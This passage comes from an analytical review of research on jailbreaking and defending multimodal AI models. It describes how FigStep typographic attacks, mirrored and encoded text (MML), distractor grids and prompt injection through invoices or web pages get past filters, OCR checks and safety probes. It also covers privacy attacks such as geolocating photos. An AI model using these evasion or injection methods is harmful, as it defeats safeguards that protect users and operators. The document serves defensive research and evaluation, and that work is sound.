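A defender can also try to remove the attack before the image reaches the model. Fan and colleagues mention image processing only as something to combine with AdvPT, although Qi and colleagues had already tried a method called DiffPure on their own jailbreak images. DiffPure adds random noise to drown out the attacker's pattern. It then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures, to restore a natural-looking image. The noisy image is

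*x*ₜ = √*α*ₜ *x*₀ + √(1 − *α*ₜ) *η*,

where *x*₀ is the uploaded image, *η* is random noise and √(1 − *α*ₜ) sets the amount of noise. Qi and colleagues tried three amounts on MiniGPT-4 with the prompts they had used to test the attack. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs, which was 34.8% with an ordinary image.

| Limit on the alteration | No cleaning | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
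|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| None | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

For the faintest alteration, the middle setting removed about 86% of the increase in toxic output, since (53.6 − 37.5) / (53.6 − 34.8) ≈ 0.86. The lower and higher settings removed only 20% and 29%. Qi and colleagues describe all three settings as effective, which is too generous for this image but fair for the rest of the table, where eight of the nine results are below the ordinary rate or within five points of it. Oddly, the faintest alteration was the hardest to remove, which may be a quirk of the particular image. A defender who has to choose one setting in advance can't count on getting the best figure in each row.

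DiffPure is unlikely to help much against FigStep, because large lettering is part of the picture that the diffusion model is meant to restore. Cleaning can also damage harmless images. When Gong and colleagues added random noise to images, LLaVA answered 22 of 30 ordinary questions correctly instead of 24, and MiniGPT-4 answered 13 instead of 15. A company that processes scanned contracts might find even a small loss of detail unacceptable.

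### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence can look strong only because nobody has tried to get around it. Qi and colleagues did not test DiffPure against an attack designed to defeat it, and they warn that it might fail against one.

An obvious defence against FigStep is to extract any text from the image and check it for harmful content. Gong and colleagues found that a standard text-recognition tool detected the lettering in 89% of their images, but Llama 2 flagged only 40% of the text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool only 30%. They then made the lettering almost the same colour as the background. According to an automated judge, the attack still succeeded on 64% of questions with LLaVA, compared with 72% for the plain version.

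OpenAI had a text-recognition check of this kind in GPT-4V. Plain FigStep images succeeded on 34% of questions on that model, compared with 18% for typed requests. The low-contrast version succeeded on 52%, and splitting the words across several images raised the rate to 70%. Testing GPT-4V with only the plain images would therefore have found less than half the success rate of the split version. On GPT-4o, the split version succeeded on 62% of questions and the plain one on 48%.

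RoCLIP did better in a test of this kind. Yang and colleagues considered an attacker who chooses categories that look alike, such as cats and dogs, so that the caption pool might supply the false label by accident. They report that the defence still worked. Even if it had failed here, it would have left the attacker with far fewer targets to choose from.

A separate classifier that screens uploaded pictures faces the same problem as the model it protects, because it also has to interpret the image. Nie and colleagues altered unsafe pictures in a way that works across different encoders and made GPT-5.5 miss most of them, so adding a second classifier might not help much.

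Filters and image cleaning also protect only models that the developer hosts. As Qi and colleagues note, someone who downloads an open model can leave these defences out. For open models, safety has to come from training, and further training can weaken it.

### Attacks that fall outside these defences

The main types of defence have changed little since the survey. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues divided defences against visual jailbreaks into altering the prompt, evaluating the response and fine-tuning the model. They recommended using several together, for instance by comparing answers to altered queries, reviewing the output and including adversarial examples in preference training. Combining defences can help because one might catch what another missed, as MLLM-Protector might with a FigStep answer that got past JailGuard, but it helps less when they all miss the same attacks.

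The encoder is one such blind spot. In Liu and colleagues' four-level scheme, JailGuard, AdaShield and ECSO work mainly at the input, InferAligner at the generator and MLLM-Protector at the output. None of the five corrects a misleading embedding. If a model describes a street as a kitchen, the request and the answer both look harmless, so most of these checks have nothing to flag.

Prompt injection has a similar advantage, and Fan and colleagues list no defence designed for it. If the model followed the dishonest supplier's printed instruction to approve an invoice, its answer would look like ordinary business, and MLLM-Protector would not flag it. JailGuard's altered copies of the invoice would probably all produce similar answers, because clear print stays legible after small changes. If ECSO acted at all, its description of the image might copy the supplier's instruction into the prompt.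 A protective prompt could tell the model to ignore commands in documents, but LLaVA's unchanged 92% in the FigStep test suggests that this would not work on some models. The company would be safer if the model could not approve a payment without a person's agreement.

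## The four open problems

Fan and colleagues end their survey with four problems that they considered unsolved in 2024. Researchers had no consistent way to measure the danger of an attack, knew little about privacy in MLLMs, had few methods for extending safety training to images, and could not explain why the attacks worked.

### Measuring success

"Unbridled Icarus" criticizes the field's measurement of attacks because there was no agreed definition of a successful one. It gives the example of a jailbreak that aims for an answer opening with "Sure, here is". A model can produce those words and then write something harmless, and a test that checks only the opening will still record a success.

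The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the two papers the survey cites for it. FigStep, by Gong and colleagues, involves no optimisation and defines success as an answer that serves the purpose of the forbidden request. Jailbreak in Pieces, by Shayegani and colleagues, matches an image's embedding to that of a dangerous picture or word and has no target sentence. The objection applies to attacks that maximise the probability of a chosen text, especially one by Carlini and colleagues that, as Shayegani and colleagues describe it, fixes only the opening of the harmful answer. It also applies to any test that only searches answers for stock refusals.

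A better measure had appeared two months before the survey. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a judge model read the request and the answer. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8,

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* are the two ratings. This is the mean of the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model writes "Sure, here is a guide" and adds nothing useful. It has not refused, but both ratings are 1, so the score is 0, the same as for a refusal. A detailed answer with ratings of 5 and 4 scores 7/8, or 0.875. A search for refusal phrases would count both answers as successes.

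Souly and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On the same scale, searching for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.01. The phrase search overestimated harm partly because jailbreaks often make a model less capable. The researchers tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

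The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested text attacks that translate a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% by keyword search and 2.7% when another model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. In 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. StrongREJECT also did consistently well on both datasets in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), although ambiguous answers that stop short of a refusal remained hard to classify.

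Souly and colleagues designed their benchmark for text and were unsure whether it would suit multimodal models. In October 2026, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues applied it to images in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* They sent its 313 forbidden requests to five models using four families of attack. These were FigStep; MML, which disguises the text in an image and tells the model how to decode it; CS-DJ, which scatters parts of the request among distracting pictures in a grid of twelve tiles; and VisCo, which surrounds the request with an invented visual context. The table gives the percentage of requests that scored at least 0.5.

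| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 0 | 1 | 13 | 29 | 73 |
| MML, mirrored text | 81 | 2 | 90 | 96 | 78 |
| MML, encoded text | 83 | 0 | 41 | 95 | 39 |
| CS-DJ | 28 | 32 | 29 | 60 | 84 |
| VisCo | 26 | 3 | 24 | 57 | 67 |

The images clearly matter, since GPT-4o answered 28% of requests under CS-DJ but only 1.3% of the plain requests and none when a harmless, unrelated picture accompanied them. But FigStep's success rate of zero on GPT-4o is hard to reconcile with the 48% that Gong and colleagues reported for the same attack. The two teams used different questions and judging methods, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between, so it is unclear how much of the difference reflects better safety.

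Small details of how an attack is built can affect its success rate as much as the choice of attack. On Gemma-3-4B, CS-DJ succeeded 60% of the time with white padding around its tiles and 41% with different padding and borders. This 19-point gap is only suggestive, because it comes from one model and one answer per request, but it is far larger than the 3-point gap between CS-DJ and VisCo on the same model. Chen and colleagues also found that success rates typically differed by about 10 points between two judge models, and by 18 points in one case. A five-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that one attack is more effective than another.

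Even an attack success rate of zero needs checking. When Chen and colleagues filled CS-DJ's distracting tiles with random noise, the provider's service returned an error or an empty reply to all 313 requests sent to Claude, according to the logs. Claude appeared to resist every request, but the test did not measure whether the model itself would refuse.

Fan and colleagues thought successful prompt injection was hard to define because an observer would have to prove from later text that a particular prompt had entered the model. AI agents have made success easier to define because a tester can check what the agent did. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks used in *Render Before Reading* (2026), an attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, so a transfer to the wrong account counts as a failure. AgentDojo separately checks whether the agent finished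 the user's task.

*AgentHijack* (2026) divides the outcome into the text the model writes, the action the software extracts from that text, and the effect on the environment. With the dishonest supplier's invoice, the model might write that it will approve the payment, but the software might not turn this into a valid command, or the command might not change the accounts. The effect on the environment is the best measure of harm, but the earlier stages are better for judging the model, since an agent that tries to pay the wrong account has obeyed the attacker even if the payment fails.

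A cautious agent can also look more secure than it is. *Render Before Reading* reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the agent often put off financial actions when details were missing. The experiments therefore instructed it to act without asking for clarification. Agents that do act can be highly vulnerable. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), which has 306 cases of malicious instructions displayed on web pages, attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that operate a computer and up to 100% of the time against agents that operate only a browser.

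### Privacy

Fan and colleagues expected images to make privacy risks worse, and noted that few researchers had studied the question for MLLMs. They describe three kinds of attack. If a model were trained on a family's photographs, an attacker could use membership inference to determine whether a particular photograph was in the training data, attribute inference to deduce a fact such as where the family lives, or data extraction to recover the data itself. For text, *Retracing the Past* (2025) counts a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens match the training data exactly. No equally simple test exists for a photograph that a model can only describe in words.

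The evidence on leakage from training images is mixed. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-3-4B to name invented people in pictures. As a stand-in for private data, they printed a "favourite number", irrelevant to the task, on each picture. They then tested whether the model made smaller errors on a picture with the person's true number than on one with somebody else's. At first, this test identified the true number no more often than chance (50%). After 100 passes through the data, it did so about 70% of the time.

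The model had therefore retained something about a detail it didn't need to learn. But Wen and colleagues almost never got it to state the number, and 100 passes is a lot of repetition. Their test also needs the model's numerical error, which users of a commercial service can't see. But *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing* (2025) describes a way to infer whether an image was in the training data from the model's written answers alone.

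Attribute inference looks like the more immediate threat, and it doesn't require the photograph to have been in the model's training data. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 ordinary outdoor pictures from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. They had a model list visual clues and then narrow the location step by step. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of the pictures within one kilometre and 58.5% within 25 kilometres, at a cost of about 17 cents each. GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% and 48.4%. All but 46 of the pictures came from existing datasets, so some may have been in the models' training data. Even so, a stalker with no special skill could now try this on any holiday photo.

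Fan and colleagues propose two remedies, differential privacy and machine unlearning. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. For two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, a procedure *M* must satisfy

*P*(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* *P*(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

for every set *S* of possible results. A smaller *ε* or *δ* gives stronger protection. Developers usually achieve this by capping the influence of each example and adding random noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

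Ngong, Reza and Near (2026), in *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, measured how much differential privacy reduces performance when a trained model learns from hundreds of private examples. On VizWiz, a test that asks questions about photographs, the model scored 35% without the examples, 55% with them and 50% with them under differential privacy at *ε* = 1. Privacy thus removed a quarter of the gain from the examples. This is encouraging, but the method protects only the added examples, not the data the model learned in pre-training.

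Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without training the model again from scratch. Wen and colleagues taught a model to recognise people from pictures, then tried to make it forget them by retraining it on written descriptions paired with the wrong names. The model became worse at recognising the descriptions, but only slightly worse at recognising the pictures. So if a company used only a customer's text records for unlearning, the model might still be able to name that customer from a photograph. Wen and colleagues used this simple method because a more common one badly damaged the model, and the effects of better methods may carry over more fully from text to pictures.

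Later training can also make a model leak private data that earlier tests failed to extract. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) found that training text models on harmless facts made previously memorised email addresses easier to extract. The models' reasoning and refusals changed little, so the usual pre-release tests would miss the problem.

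Neither remedy stops a model from working out where someone took a new photograph. Shi and colleagues' method instead alters small clues in a picture before its owner posts it, so that the picture points to a plausible but false location. With these changes, Gemini-3-Flash placed 3.8% of pictures within one kilometre of their true location, down from 25.7%. The method makes the picture slightly false, and the owner has to use it before anyone else obtains the original.

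### Safety training across text and images

Fan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had designed most safety training for text alone and lacked mature methods and good datasets for images. The attack results support this claim, and the way developers train these models helps explain why.

Text-only safety training covers only inputs built from a fixed vocabulary. When developers add vision, they train the system to minimise

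−log *p*(*y* | *P*(*E*(*x*)), *t*),

where *y* is the correct caption or answer, *P*(*E*(*x*)) is the converted image and *t* is the typed question. The formula has no term for refusals, which is the gap that FigStep exploits. The converted image can also take values that match no word at all, so it may carry the meaning of a forbidden request into a region where the model never learned to refuse.

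Developers can block one form of an attack without fixing the underlying weakness. In Chen and colleagues' October experiment, GPT-4o gave no useful answers to harmful requests printed plainly in an image, but it answered 81% of them when the text was mirrored and came with decoding instructions.

Zong and colleagues posted VLGuard, an early attempt at a remedy, in February 2024. The survey's table of defences does not include it. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Zong and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on a filtered dataset and reported that safety alignment was weaker through the visual input. Their title describes safety fine-tuning "at (almost) no cost". Fan and colleagues had worried that extending human feedback to images would take a lot of resources, and supervised fine-tuning, which RTVLM also used, offered a way to start with fewer.

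Fan and colleagues thought reinforcement learning from AI feedback might become the main method of safety training for multimodal models because it takes less human labour. In this method, another model compares answers in place of people, often by following written principles.

Later evidence doesn't confirm this. VLGuard relies on supervised examples. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues listed instruction tuning, human feedback, preference optimisation and protective prompts as the common approaches. Preference optimisation trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, but the term doesn't specify whether a person or a model chooses the better one. DRESS, which learns from GPT-4's comments, was already using AI feedback for a multimodal model before the survey appeared.

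Developers' own documents are not much more informative. Anthropic has used AI feedback to train its Claude models, under the name Constitutional AI, so the method is important. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists public information, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers, but doesn't specify who or what judged the model's answers. OpenAI also credits "new robustness safety training techniques" with making GPT-6 Astra more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, a phrase that could cover almost any method. The forecast may still prove right, but outsiders couldn't check it unless a company disclosed much more about its training.

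Using a model to give feedback has another difficulty, which Fan and colleagues don't raise. The model can misread an image, just as a classifier that screens uploaded pictures can, and it may then reward answers that training should discourage. Human reviewers would be less likely to make this mistake, at least with altered photographs that look normal to them.

### Signals inside the model

The fourth problem was that researchers kept finding attacks without explaining them. Fan and colleagues pointed to one study as a promising start. It examined the scores a multimodal model gives to every possible first token of its answer. The scores contained enough information to identify jailbreaks, deceptive questions and questions that could not be answered from the image.

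This is possible because the scores hold far more information than the one token the model goes on to choose. A model that is about to comply may still give some probability to words that open a refusal. A linear probe, a simple classifier, can learn to recognise such patterns from labelled examples. It computes

*q* = *σ*(*w* · *z* + *b*),

where *z* is the list of scores, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and *σ* converts the result into a probability *q* that the request is a jailbreak. Fan and colleagues conclude that models "implicitly know" early on when they are producing inappropriate content. That wording goes further than the evidence. The probe shows that the information is present, which doesn't mean that the model uses it when deciding whether to refuse.

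With this defence, the operator can check a request after computing a single token, whereas JailGuard has to generate several complete answers. But the probe depends on the attacks in its training examples and may miss new ones. An attacker who has the model's weights and knows the probe can also optimise an image to lower *q* while raising the probability of a harmful answer, because both calculations are differentiable.

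The signal could be weaker for images, because Gong and colleagues found that harmful and harmless image requests overlap inside two models. This need not contradict the first-token finding, since a probe is trained specifically to separate the two groups and may detect a small difference that a general comparison hides. But the overlap does mean that a probe trained on typed requests could fail on images.

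The October study gives some evidence about how images weaken refusal. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B with images whose scenes were generated to suit each harmful request, then swapped the scenes between requests. The instructions and the general kind of picture stayed the same, but the attack's success rate fell by 0.12. From a breakdown of the scores, they attributed about 54% of the fall to changes in refusal, so a relevant picture seems to make this model more willing to answer. They found no significant effect in the other four models.

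Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models but did not find one. Qwen paid disproportionate attention to the tiles containing the harmful text, but the amount of attention did not vary with the attack's success. They also measured how strongly Qwen and Gemma favoured "yes" over "no" when asked whether an image was related to the request. Gemma favoured "yes" more strongly for random noise than for the scenes made for the request. Qwen's results varied too much from image to image to support or rule out an explanation based on relevance. Their standard deviation was about 7, while the differences between types of image were less than 2.
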